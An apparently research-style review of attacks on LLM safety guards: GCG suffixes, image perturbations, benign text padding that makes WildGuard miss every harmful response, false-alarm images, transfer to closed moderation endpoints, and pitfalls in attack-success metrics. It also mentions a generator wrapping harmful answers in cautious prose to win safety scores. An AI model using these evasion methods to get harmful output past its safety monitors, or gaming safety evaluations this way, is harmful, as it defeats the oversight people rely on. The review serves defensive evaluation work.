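WildGuard did much better than the others, possibly because it was trained on disguised prompts. Instructions and distractions in ordinary language resemble those prompts much more than a GCG suffix does.

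The results on unattacked text do not strongly support another possible explanation, that WildGuard flags more text in general. WildGuard was harder to fool in finance than on texts about European data protection law, even though it made fewer false alarms in finance. Kang and colleagues built their dataset with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, so the false positive rates can be calculated from the reported recall and F1. In finance, WildGuard flagged only about 1% of the safe texts, and the attack got 3.6% of the harmful ones through. On the data protection texts, it flagged about 82% of the safe ones, and the attack got 35.6% of the harmful ones through.

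The 19.8% does not measure how WildGuard would do under GCG. Kang and colleagues say that feedback from a model guided changes to the suffixes. If that model was not WildGuard, the result measures how well the suffixes transfer to WildGuard, and a search guided by WildGuard's own verdict could succeed more often. A search using WildGuard's gradients could do better still, because it would not be limited to persuasive prose. WildGuard can also fail badly without any optimization. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), adding harmless text to responses raised its miss rate as a judge of those responses from 2% to 100%.

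The two studies differ most on Granite Guardian. Its models held up well against the JRC's 84 templates, but the 5B model did worst against refined suffixes. The studies tested different versions, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a guard's ranking depends heavily on the type of attack, and the winner of one test may not be the most robust guard overall.

Kang and colleagues also found that, on texts based on the EU's AI Act, the guards were harder to fool about practices that the law bans than about less strictly regulated ones. WildGuard's failure rate on the banned practices was close to zero. If the same pattern holds for GCG, the blatant prompts in the JRC study were among the harder ones to get past a guard, and borderline requests would need even less optimization.

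### Guards released in 2025 and 2026

A search of research preprints found no gradient attack on the text verdicts of WildGuard, Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. The search was limited, so such attacks may exist. The JRC results for Granite Guardian only go up to version 3.1, and IBM has since released several newer ones.

Some of these guards have been tested on fixed prompts. In Young's comparison of ten guards, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, followed by WildGuard at 82.8% and Granite Guardian 3.3 at 81.0%. The Llama Guard models labeled 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts correctly but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful ones. These figures don't measure how a guard would respond to a search on its weights. In the JRC study, Llama Guard 3 8B and Granite Guardian 3.1 8B both missed 1% of the prompts without an attack, but with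 a one-token attack they missed 54% and 13%, respectively.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) gives some evidence that Llama Guard 4's verdicts change easily. The researchers added retrieved documents to each guard's input, as a chatbot does when it looks up information before answering. This changed 24% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts on prompts, the highest rate among the guards tested, and 90% of those changes were for the worse. Llama Guard 3 was the most stable of the Llama Guards on prompts, but it was less stable than Llama Guard 4 on responses.

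The same test included OpenAI's general gpt-oss models, on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based. Both changed fewer verdicts on prompts than the Llama Guards did, but the 20b model was the least reliable of all the guards on responses. Nobody had optimized the documents to fool a guard, so an attacker who chose them for that purpose would probably change more verdicts.

Results on related models suggest that GCG would work against WildGuard. It is built on Mistral 7B, as are MD-Judge and the Mistral chat model, which missed between 86% and 100% of harmful prompts when four tokens were added. WildGuard's training on disguised prompts might lower that figure, but Granite Guardian's results suggest that adversarial training data is not enough on its own.

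The case is also fairly strong for Llama Guard 4 and the standard version of Qwen3Guard, because both give a short verdict without reasoning first. Llama Guard 4 is somewhat larger than any model in the JRC study, but size brought no clear benefit there. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", so the attacker's target depends on the mode. In strict mode the attack has to move a text to "safe", while in loose mode "controversial" is enough.

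The results are least informative about gpt-oss-safeguard, because it reasons before giving a verdict and the JRC study included no guard that does. This reasoning means a search takes more compute, but the search might still succeed.

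## Screening responses and images under attack

In Bassani and Sanchez's tests, the attacker could edit the text that the guard judged. When a guard screens the chatbot's responses, the attacker can usually edit only the prompt. In November 2024, Meta published a test of how much this restriction helps the defense, using Llama Guard 3 Vision, its guard for conversations about images. Later studies looked at harmless text added around a harmful response, and at altered images that make a guard block harmless requests.

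### What a response guard takes as input

A response guard usually receives the prompt along with the response. In its Llama Guard 4 documentation, Meta tells developers to omit the response when the guard is judging a prompt but to include both when it is judging a response, because the prompt provides important context. Without the prompt, a reply such as "Yes, twice a week is enough" could be about watering a plant or poisoning a relative.

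When the guard screens a response, its input also includes the prompt, so an attacker can use a suffix or an altered image in the prompt to affect the verdict. The template tells the guard to assess only the last message from one speaker, but the rest of the conversation may still affect the verdict. Hiding the prompt from the guard would prevent such attacks, but the guard would then misjudge replies whose meaning depends on the question.

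Screening prompts also gives different results from screening responses when nobody is attacking. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 62% of harmful prompts with a false positive rate of 5.2%, and 92% of harmful responses with a false positive rate of 1.6%. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguous prompts. A user may upload a picture of several objects and ask how to buy "this", and the guard cannot tell which object the user means until it sees the response, which often makes that clear.

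Screening responses also gives the generator a chance to answer a harmful prompt safely, according to Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4. In some of Meta's internal tests, screening prompts prevented more harmful output than screening responses did, but it led to more refusals.

### Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision

Chi and colleagues assumed an attacker with white-box access. They used GCG to add a suffix to 100 harmful conversations without images, and PGD to alter the image in another 100 with images. In the table, a "small" image change alters each color value by at most 8 out of 255, and "unlimited" means that the attacker can replace the whole image. The last column, calculated from the miss rates, counts only the items that the guard had caught before the attack.

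| What the guard judged | What the attacker changed | Missed before | Missed after | Correct verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Suffix on the prompt | 4% | 72% | 71% |
| Response to a text prompt | Suffix on the prompt | 16% | 30% | 17% |
| Response to a text prompt | Suffix on the response | 16% | 75% | 70% |
| Prompt with an image | Image, small change | 21% | 70% | 62% |
| Prompt with an image | Image, unlimited | 21% | 82% | 77% |
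| Response to a prompt with an image | Image, small change | 6% | 22% | 17% |
| Response to a prompt with an image | Image, unlimited | 6% | 27% | 22% |

Adding a suffix to the prompt changed 71% of the correct verdicts on prompts but only 17% of the correct verdicts on responses. Small changes to images produced almost the same gap between prompts and responses.

However, the guard was no more robust at judging responses than prompts if the attacker could edit the response. Adding a suffix to the response changed 70% of the correct verdicts, nearly the same share as adding one to the prompt did when the guard judged prompts. The attack's success therefore depended mainly on whether the attacker could edit the text being judged.

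The guard's training may explain this. Meta trained it on both harmful and harmless responses, and a harmful prompt can lead to either. To label responses correctly, the guard had to learn to base its verdict mostly on the response.

GCG may also work better when its suffix is near the end of the input. In both tests where it did well, the suffix came at the end of the conversation, while in the test where it did poorly, a full response followed the suffix. But the image attack shows a similar gap and does not depend on adding text at the end, which suggests that position is not the whole explanation.

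Chi and colleagues conclude that the guard relies mainly on the response, "effectively ignoring prompt-based attacks". This is too strong, since a small change to the image raised the share of missed responses from 6% to 22%, an increase they acknowledge is substantial. The sample is also small, so the true share of response verdicts changed by the prompt suffix could be anywhere from about 10% to 26%.

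Even with no limit on changes to the image, the attack left 18% of the harmful prompts and 73% of the harmful responses flagged. In those cases, the search found no image that outweighed the harmful text still in the conversation.

### Why the response is harder to control

Chi and colleagues placed the suffix in the response themselves. A real attacker would have to get the generator to answer a harmful request despite its refusal training, and to include the suffix word for word in its answer. A GCG suffix is usually a string of unrelated tokens, which a chat model may alter or leave out.

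The attacker would also need to know which suffix to use. Meta optimized each suffix for the specific response it followed. A service hides the responses that its guard blocks, so the attacker would need a universal suffix that works after almost any response.

Finding a suffix is easier if the generator also has open weights. The attacker can then run both models privately, read the harmful response and search for a suffix before contacting the service. But the service may use hidden instructions or random sampling, so its response will often differ from the attacker's copy, and the suffix would have to work despite those differences.

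The 30% miss rate for a suffix on the prompt was also measured under conditions that most attackers don't have. Chi and colleagues optimized the suffix with knowledge of the harmful response, and they kept that response fixed when they added the suffix. In a live service, the suffix could change the response or cause the generator to refuse.

Meta recommends screening both prompts and responses, but tested the two separately. On the same 100 text conversations, suffixes added to the prompt got 72 prompts and 30 responses past the guard. An equally strong search against a service that screens both could therefore succeed on at most about 30 conversations. The number would probably be lower, because a single suffix would have to get both the prompt and the response past the guard.

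Chi and colleagues consider their results a reasonable upper bound on the guard's vulnerability in practice. That is fair with respect to the attacker's knowledge, but a better search might find many more successful attacks, as Bassani and Sanchez's results on Meta's text guards suggest. Running the same search a little longer would probably have added few, since most successful searches finished in less than half the allowed time.

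### What Meta reported for Llama Guard 4

Llama Guard 4 has since replaced Llama Guard 3 Vision and, according to its model card, also accepts several images in one prompt. Meta warns that the new model may be susceptible to adversarial attacks, but the card includes no results from an attack like the one in 2024. Meta's published measurements for an image guard under white-box attack are still the 2024 figures, which may not apply to Llama Guard 4.

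The Llama Guard 4 model card reports that, in ordinary conversations where the prompt included one image, the guard caught 41% of harmful responses and flagged 9% of harmless ones. The card lists this as a 10% improvement in recall over Llama Guard 3 Vision, so the older guard caught only about a third of the harmful responses on this test set.

In 2024, Meta reported that the same older guard caught 92% of harmful responses. The two internal test sets evidently differ, and the newer figures give every harm category equal weight. Changing the test set raised the guard's miss rate from 8% to about two thirds, a far larger increase than any image attack caused. A service that relies on screening responses therefore needs to measure how many harmful responses the guard misses in ordinary use, as well as how many more it misses under attack.

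### Harmless text around a harmful response

An attack on the response does not have to use gradients. Eiras and colleagues at Dynamo AI tested four open models that researchers use to judge whether a chatbot's response is harmful. Three, Llama Guard 3 8B, ShieldGemma 9B and WildGuard, are also guards, and the fourth is the HarmBench classifier.

The researchers chose 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from a public set that three people had labeled. They added long passages of harmless prose either after each response or both before and after it. They used the same passages for every response and kept the original text in full, so the harmful responses were still harmful.

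In a separate test, a language model rewrote the responses in other styles without trying to fool the judges. The table gives the false negative rate for each judge. "Story style" means the model rewrote the response as a narrative.

| Judge | Original | Story style | Harmless text after | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
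| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 28% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses, but it labeled all 100 safe when harmless text was added. Llama Guard 3 did much better, although its misses rose from 2 to 14 when harmless text surrounded the response.

Llama Guard 3's false alarms fell at the same time, from 6 to 2 of the 50 harmless responses. The added text seems to have lowered its scores in general, so a stricter threshold might catch some of the missed responses.

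Gröndahl and colleagues had found the same weakness in hate-speech detectors, but WildGuard may also have treated the whole response as a refusal. Its makers also trained it to recognize refusals, and the passages that Eiras and colleagues added read like a chatbot declining a request. Repeating the test with harmless text on an unrelated subject would help show whether the refusal-like wording was the reason.

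The HarmBench classifier was the most resistant to harmless passages added after each response, but its false negative rate rose from 12% to 94% when the researchers made the added text much longer. Its resistance to the shorter passages therefore does not show that it had learned to ignore harmless text.

Telling the judge that the response was safe had almost no effect on these four models but a large effect on Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge from Atla, which then misclassified 90% of the harmful responses and 90% of the harmless ones. The added text seems to have reversed most of Selene Mini's verdicts rather than made it label every response safe.

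A guard can miss more harm when responses are rewritten as stories, even if nobody is trying to fool it. People who relabeled the stories without seeing the original labels chose the same labels every time, yet three of the four judges missed more of the harmful responses in story form than in the original. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer, but it flagged 18% of the harmless stories, up from 12% of the harmless originals. Rewriting the responses as lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

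These results weaken one of Meta's reasons for thinking that the response is hard to attack. An attacker who cannot see the response needs a passage that works when added to the end of almost any text, and one fixed passage worked against WildGuard on every harmful response in the sample. A chat model is also more likely to reproduce ordinary prose than a string of unrelated tokens.

The attacker still has to get the passage into the response. Eiras and colleagues consider two ways to do this. Someone may have fine-tuned the generator to evade safety checks, or a user's prompt may cause an ordinary generator to add the passage. They think the second is highly likely to work on at least some models, but they did not test it and added the passages themselves. The 100% is therefore the rate at which WildGuard misses responses that already contain the passage, not the failure rate of a complete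 service.

A malicious generator matters to companies that host other people's models and to researchers who use these judges to compare models. A model that surrounds its harmful answers with cautious prose could get a good safety score without being safer.

### Altered images that cause false alarms

Chi and colleagues do not consider false alarms a useful goal for an attacker. That makes sense if the attacker is the user, since a false alarm would only block the attacker's own request, but it does not hold when an attacker can put content into other people's conversations.

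Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, studied this case with images. In their scenario, an attacker makes slight changes to ordinary pictures and posts them online. When other people download the pictures and upload them to a chatbot or image editor, the service's guard blocks their requests. The attacker could be a competitor who wants the service to seem unreliable.

The attacker does not know what people will ask about a picture, so the changes have to work with many different requests. Shi and colleagues altered each picture so that the guard's internal representation of it resembled those of a collection of unsafe images, and so that an "unsafe" verdict became more probable. They then had GPT-4o mini write ten everyday requests for each picture. For a photo of a teal van, these included a question about the shade of paint and a request to make the van red.

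The table gives the share of harmless cases that each guard flagged when the attack could change color values by up to 16 levels out of 255. The images came from two public datasets, TextVQA and VQAv2. The researchers had removed images and requests that caused false alarms without an attack, so the rates before the attack were zero or close to it.

| Guard | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 82.8% | 84.3% |
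| LLaVA-Guard | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Guard | 85.9% | 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 75.6% | 77.2% |

Halving the allowed change to 8 levels reduced the rates for Llama Guard 3 Vision only slightly, to 78.4% and 80.5%. ShieldVLM, which reasons about the image and text before giving a verdict, had the lowest rates at the larger budget but still flagged about three quarters of the harmless cases. Reasoning first did not prevent this attack, although the result may not carry over to attacks on text.

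For the same small change of 8 levels, Meta's evasion attack had altered 62% of the correct verdicts on prompts. False alarms might plausibly be easier to cause than missed detections, because one harmful part is enough to make a request unsafe. An image that the guard classifies as unsafe can therefore trigger a block whatever the text says, while an image meant to hide a harmful request has to outweigh the text. The comparison doesn't prove this, because Shi and colleagues used different pictures and a much longer search.

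An attacker could also choose why an image was blocked. Shi and colleagues made Llama Guard 3 Vision label harmless pictures as violent crime in 80.6% of cases and as sex-related crime in 79.8%. If a service suspends accounts for serious violations, an innocent user could lose access over an ordinary photo.

An attacker needs to know which guard the service runs, because the altered images rarely fooled other guards. Images optimized against one of the four guards caused false alarms on another in at most 3.7% of cases. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the guards' different vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for the rest of the model. By that reasoning, an image might transfer more easily between models that share an encoder. According to Meta, Llama Guard 4 shares its encoder with the Llama 4 Scout and Maverick chat models, but neither study tested transfer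 among them.

Ordinary image processing gives only partial protection. With the smaller change, JPEG compression reduced the false alarm rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, blurring reduced it to 67.0%, and averaging neighboring pixels to 61.4%.

The damage also depends on how many people use the altered pictures. Scattering a few altered landscape photos across the internet would probably affect very few requests to any one service, but altering a picture that many customers are likely to upload, such as a popular product photo, could do more harm.

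Shi and colleagues tested only guards that screen users' requests. Meta's results suggest that an image has much less influence when the guard classifies the response, so a service that screens only responses might have fewer of these false alarms.

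## What a reported attack success rate does and does not show

Suppose an attack gets 54 of 100 harmful prompts past a guard. This success rate depends on the guard, but also on which prompts the testers chose, how many attempts they made, where they set the threshold and who labeled the results. Two careful tests of the same guard can therefore produce very different rates.

### Sample size

If the 100 prompts are a random sample from a larger group, 54% is an estimate for that group, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far off it could reasonably be. One common formula is the Wilson score interval, which *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses in its tests of jailbreak defenses:

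(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured share, n is the number of items and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 44% to 63% for 54 of 100, and from 51% to 57% for 540 of 1,000.

Comparisons between guards are even less certain. If one guard misses 54 of 100 prompts and another misses 61 of a separate 100, the first guard's true miss rate could be anywhere from 21 points lower than the second's to 7 points higher. Testing both guards on the same prompts can narrow this range if the report states how many prompts got past only one of them.

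A count of zero also does not show that the true rate is zero. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an automated evaluator wrongly flagged none of 100 harmless responses from the chat model Opus 4.7, but the interval for its false positive rate extends to 3.7%.

The formula for the uncertainty in a success rate assumes that the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of each of ten requests make 100 prompts, but a guard that flags one wording of a request will probably flag most of the others. The uncertainty is then closer to that of a sample of ten.

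A narrow interval can also mislead, because it accounts only for chance variation in which prompts were sampled. In Young's test, the interval around Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy was 83.4% to 87.1%, but this range does not predict accuracy on a different mix of prompts, since the guard did far worse on new prompts.

### What the attack added

Some of the 54 prompts may have passed without an attack. If the guard already missed 20, the attack added only 34 points.

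Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking only texts that every guard had flagged, but this also excluded harmful texts that at least one guard had missed. The remaining texts are probably clearer cases of harm, so the rates may understate how well the attack would work on ordinary harmful text.

Comparing against unattacked prompts is also not enough, because almost any added text changes some of the guard's verdicts. If random strings of the same length as the attacker's got 30 of the 100 prompts past the guard, only 24 of the 54 points would come from the search.

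An attack success rate that counts every changed verdict as a success would overstate the harm, because some changes correct an earlier mistake. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* tested the effect of adding retrieved documents and found that an average of 72% of the changed verdicts on prompts were for the worse. The other 28% were corrections.

### The best of many attempts

Testers often count a prompt as a success if any of several variants gets through, so the rate depends on how many variants they tried. If each variant independently has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k variants works is

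1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this to two hypothetical guards that each let through 5% of single attempts overall. The first has a 5% chance of missing an attempt on any prompt. The second has a 10% chance of missing each attempt on half the prompts and never misses an attempt on the rest.

| Variants tried | Equally weak on every prompt | Weak on half the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
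| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

A single-attempt success rate cannot predict the rate after many attempts, so testers have to measure both. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) recommends reporting how much an attack's success varies with its settings and the combined coverage of its variants.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks better. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight jailbreaks on three open chat models, and two of the jailbreaks switched order in the ranking when the researchers changed the number and arrangement of attempts.

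Repeated sampling also creates more chances for a labeling error. If an automated judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unaltered request, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by a Qwen3 judge.

### The threshold

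Lowering the threshold at which a guard flags a prompt makes it look more robust. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 a guard misses 54% of attacked prompts and flags 2% of harmless ones. At 0.2 it might miss 35% and flag 9%. Two reports could then give different attack success rates for the same guard, and readers would need the false positive rates to see why. A fair comparison sets each guard's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of harmless text.

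Evaluators also have to rerun the attack at each threshold. A search that stops as soon as the score drops below 0.5 may leave many prompts with scores of 0.4. A threshold of 0.2 would catch all of those prompts, but an attacker facing that threshold would have kept searching.

### The search budget

A weak search can make a guard look robust. Gao's tests on the HarmBench classifier (HarmBench-Llama-2-13b-cls) show how large this effect can be. Both searches in the study started from harmful responses that the classifier had correctly flagged, and left the harmful text unchanged.

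A greedy search over a fixed set of harmless framings changed the verdict on 1 of 15 responses, or 6.7%. A tester who stopped there would have reported that the classifier was robust. But a small GCG search using the classifier's weights changed the verdict on 21 of 30, or 70%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 86%. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the Wilson interval for 1 of 15 reaches only 30%.

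The 70% success rate is a lower bound, because GCG attacks normally use a much larger budget. A stronger search could even exceed 86%, the upper end of the interval, because the interval accounts for the small number of responses but not for the weakness of the search. Successes had leveled off before the search ended, so running it slightly longer might have added few. But a search that tested more candidates at each step could still have changed some of the nine remaining verdicts.

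### Who decides what is harmful

An evasion counts only if the altered text is still harmful. Gao's attacks were designed to preserve the harm, but two annotators also checked a random sample of 80 changed verdicts. They agreed on 75, and a second review found that the other five were all still harmful. In two of those five, an opening refusal sentence had misled one of the annotators.

People cannot check every result of a large test, so most papers on jailbreaks use an automated judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. The judge may be a guard or a general chat model with grading instructions. Gao compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses. Precision is the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. The last column, calculated from Gao's precision, recall and accuracy figures, gives the success rate each judge would have reported.

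| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same responses would therefore give a success rate of 3% or 53%. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the three chat models, so better wording might raise their recall. Adding harmless framing around the text changed between 57% and 100% of the chat models' correct "harmful" verdicts, compared with 3.4% for the HarmBench classifier.

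Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, which would reduce the classifier's 53% to 44%. This removes false positives but does nothing about missed harm. The full relation is

share actually harmful = share flagged × precision / recall

Both corrections need precision measured on the same kind of responses. In Gao's data, the classifier flagged about 16% of harmless responses. If an attack produced harmful responses only 5% of the time, the same classifier would flag about 20% of all responses, and only a quarter of the flagged ones would be harmful. Using the published precision of 0.835 would give a corrected rate of 17%, more than three times the true rate.

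Crude judges can produce much less accurate success rates. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks written in less common languages had a 96.0% success rate when judged by keyword matching, but 2.7% when judged by Qwen3. This is probably because keyword matching looks for English refusal phrases, so it counts refusals in other languages as successful attacks. The Qwen3 judge may also miss harm in languages it handles poorly.

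### Judges on attacked responses

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested judges on responses that attacks had drawn from four open chat models. They kept only responses that one automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged, and had people rate 6,642 of them for harm. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

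The researchers then gave four other judges (Llama Guard 3, Nvidia's Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier and JailJudge) a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, on which guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to one of its captions. The HarmBench classifier had been right 90% of the time in Gao's study, but here it was right only 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered requests.

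The filtering explains part of this contrast because it removed most plain refusals, which almost any judge labels correctly. Accuracy over all the responses an attack produces would be higher. The result still undermines reported success rates, because they count only the responses that a judge has flagged.

A different threshold would not have helped much. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Combining judges did not solve the problem either, because they often gave the same wrong answer.

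The judge's errors changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, best-of-N, which generates many responses and keeps the one most likely to be harmful, had the highest raw success rate but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the judge's precision. An attack that produces up to 10,000 responses per request gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless one. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful, five independent flags give a 71% chance that at least one response is harmful.

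### Garbled text

Attacks that search for unusual token strings often make a chat model produce nonsense. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 garbled responses to GCG attacks and counted how many each judge called unsafe. WildGuard flagged 71, Llama Guard 3 flagged 15, and two versions of the HarmBench classifier flagged 13 each. If an attack produced nonsense in 30 of 100 cases and refusals in the rest, WildGuard's errors on the nonsense alone would add about 21 percentage points to the attack's reported success rate.

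The comparison with Llama Guard 3 isn't entirely fair, because WildGuard saw both the harmful prompts and the responses, while Llama Guard 3 saw only the responses. A harmful prompt can influence the verdict on a response. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a separate test of blank responses, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. But WildGuard does not flag everything, since it wrongly flagged only 5 of 200 ordinary harmless responses in the *AnchorRep* test.

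Garbled text can distort results even when researchers try to filter it out. Wertheizer and colleagues ran 2,000 attacks on a version of Llama 3 trained with Circuit Breakers, a defense that can make a model's output incoherent. Their automated pipeline counted 58 successes, but 52 were gibberish. Removing those and adding harmful answers that the pipeline had missed brought the total to 10, which lowered the success rate from 2.9% to 0.5%. The pipeline's filter had caught all 100 garbled samples in the earlier test, but the same detector had selected those samples, so a near-perfect score was almost guaranteed.

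Researchers disagree about whether a useless answer counts as a successful attack, so the same response can count as a success in one paper but not in another. Schwinn and colleagues' raters counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Wertheizer and colleagues reclassified such answers as safe when they contained nothing an attacker could use.

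### Confident mistakes

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap in each group:

error = Σ (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a guard gives 90 verdicts with an average confidence of 98% and gets 72 right, then gives 10 more with an average confidence of 70% and gets 6 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 18 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so its calibration error is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 10 = 17.2 points.

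Liu and colleagues measured how closely the confidence of nine guards matched their accuracy on 12 datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4 points, compared with 16.1 for Llama Guard 3 and 28.5 for the original Llama Guard. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

A guard's overconfidence weakens two common safeguards. A service that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers will miss the guard's high-confidence errors. Adjusting the threshold also changes few verdicts when most scores are close to 0 or 1.

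On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9 points despite an F1 of 92.8%. If both figures cover the same prompts, most of that error must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can add at most about 13 points to the calibration error.

A high-confidence verdict can still be easy to change. Liu and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 assigned "safe" a probability of 90.5% when the prompt was a single space and 53.1% when it was the single word "unsafe". Dividing the logits by a constant can improve the calibration of the scores, but it does not change their order, so every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same.

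Newer guards have similar problems. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 13.8 points for Qwen3Guard and 8.8 for its own guard. The error varies by model family. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found Granite Guardian relatively well calibrated from the start. Training for robustness to rewording reduced the error of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but even after that training, the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 had an error of about 23 points on BeaverTails.

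### What a trustworthy report contains

At a minimum, a reader should be able to find:

- the guard's exact version, instructions and threshold, and how the software treats an output with no verdict
- what the attacker could see and change, and which model the search optimized against
- the number of separate harmful requests, with a confidence interval for each rate (about 385 independent items give a margin of 5 points either way)
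- the miss rate before the attack, and after random or harmless edits of the same length
- the false positive rate at the same threshold, including on harmless text with the same kind of edits
- the success rate for a single attempt and for all attempts together, with the same number of attempts for every guard
- the search budget, whether successes were still rising when the search stopped, and the result of at least one attack designed for that guard
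- who decided that the altered text was still harmful, and what they counted as harmful
- the precision and recall of any automated judge, measured against human labels on responses from the same attacks, including a sample of those it called harmless

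## Whether attacks carry over to closed moderation endpoints

An attacker cannot compute gradients on a closed moderation endpoint, but can optimize text against an open guard and submit the result to the endpoint. In 2019, a similar attack worked on some comments sent to Perspective. Researchers have since measured transfer between several other pairs of models, but few closely resemble an open text guard paired with a closed text endpoint.

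### How to measure transfer

Researchers call the model on which the attacker optimizes the source, and the model that receives the finished texts the target. The raw transfer rate is the share of edited texts that fool the target. The normalized rate compares this with the attack's success on the source:

normalized transfer rate = success rate on the target / success rate on the source

Suppose an attacker edits 100 harmful prompts to fool an open guard and succeeds with 80. The attacker submits all 100 to an endpoint, which passes 40. The raw transfer rate is 40%, and the normalized rate is 0.40 / 0.80, or 50%.

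Fewer than half of the successful edits may have carried over, because some of the 40 that passed the endpoint may have failed on the open guard. If 4 of them did, then 36 of the 80 successful edits carried over, or 45%. As with any attack success rate, the 40 may also include prompts that the endpoint would have passed unedited.

The raw rate is more useful to a company that relies on the endpoint, while the normalized rate measures how much of an attack's success carries over to another model. The normalized rate can fall while the danger stays the same. If a longer search raised the number of prompts that fooled the open guard from 80 to all 100, and the endpoint still passed 40, the normalized rate would drop from 50% to 40%.

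A low transfer rate also means an attacker must submit more texts. If each finished text had an independent 50% chance of passing, the attacker would need two submissions on average. At 3%, the average would be about 33, and the endpoint's operator could notice the failures.

### What should help or hinder transfer

An edit transfers when a change that lowers the source's "unsafe" score also lowers the target's. For images, gradients show when to expect this. Suppose an attacker makes a small change of length r in the direction that lowers the source's gap (its "unsafe" logit minus its "safe" logit) fastest. The target's gap then falls by about

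r × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients have the same length and cos θ is 0.3, a change that lowers the source's gap by 4 lowers the target's by only 1.2. An image with a gap of 3 on both models would end at −1 on the source, which passes it, and at 1.8 on the target, which still flags it.

The formula is less accurate for text, where each swap is a large change, but the same factors should matter. Two guards fine-tuned from the same base model start with the same embeddings and much of the same internal computation, so they may share weaknesses. If a company hosts its own fine-tuned copy of Llama Guard, the endpoint is closed, but the weights of the original Llama Guard are open. By contrast, OpenAI says it built its current moderation endpoint on GPT-4o, whose weights are private.

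Similar training data should also help attacks transfer, since models can learn the same shortcuts from the same examples. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which transfer weakened when the source and target models differed in architecture, training data or that data's class balance.

Different tokenizers should hinder the transfer of GCG suffixes in particular. The search chooses a suffix as a sequence of tokens, but the endpoint receives text and splits it with its own tokenizer. One tokenizer might split the made-up word "plimbarrow" into "plim" and "barrow", and another into "pl", "imbar" and "row". The target would then process tokens that the search never tested. Tokenizer differences should affect a rewording in common words less, because most tokenizers keep common words whole.

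The two models' policies also need to overlap for an attack to carry over. If the target's policy does not cover a text, the target passes it even without an attack, so there is no "unsafe" verdict to change. If the target is stricter than the source, an edit that barely gets past the source may not get past the target.

An attacker can make transfer more likely by lowering the source model's score well below its threshold. Optimizing against several source models at once can also help, because an edit that fools all of them is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one. The endpoint's operator may clean up the text before classifying it or update the model without notice, and either could break an attack that would otherwise transfer.

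### From small toxicity classifiers to Llama Guard 2

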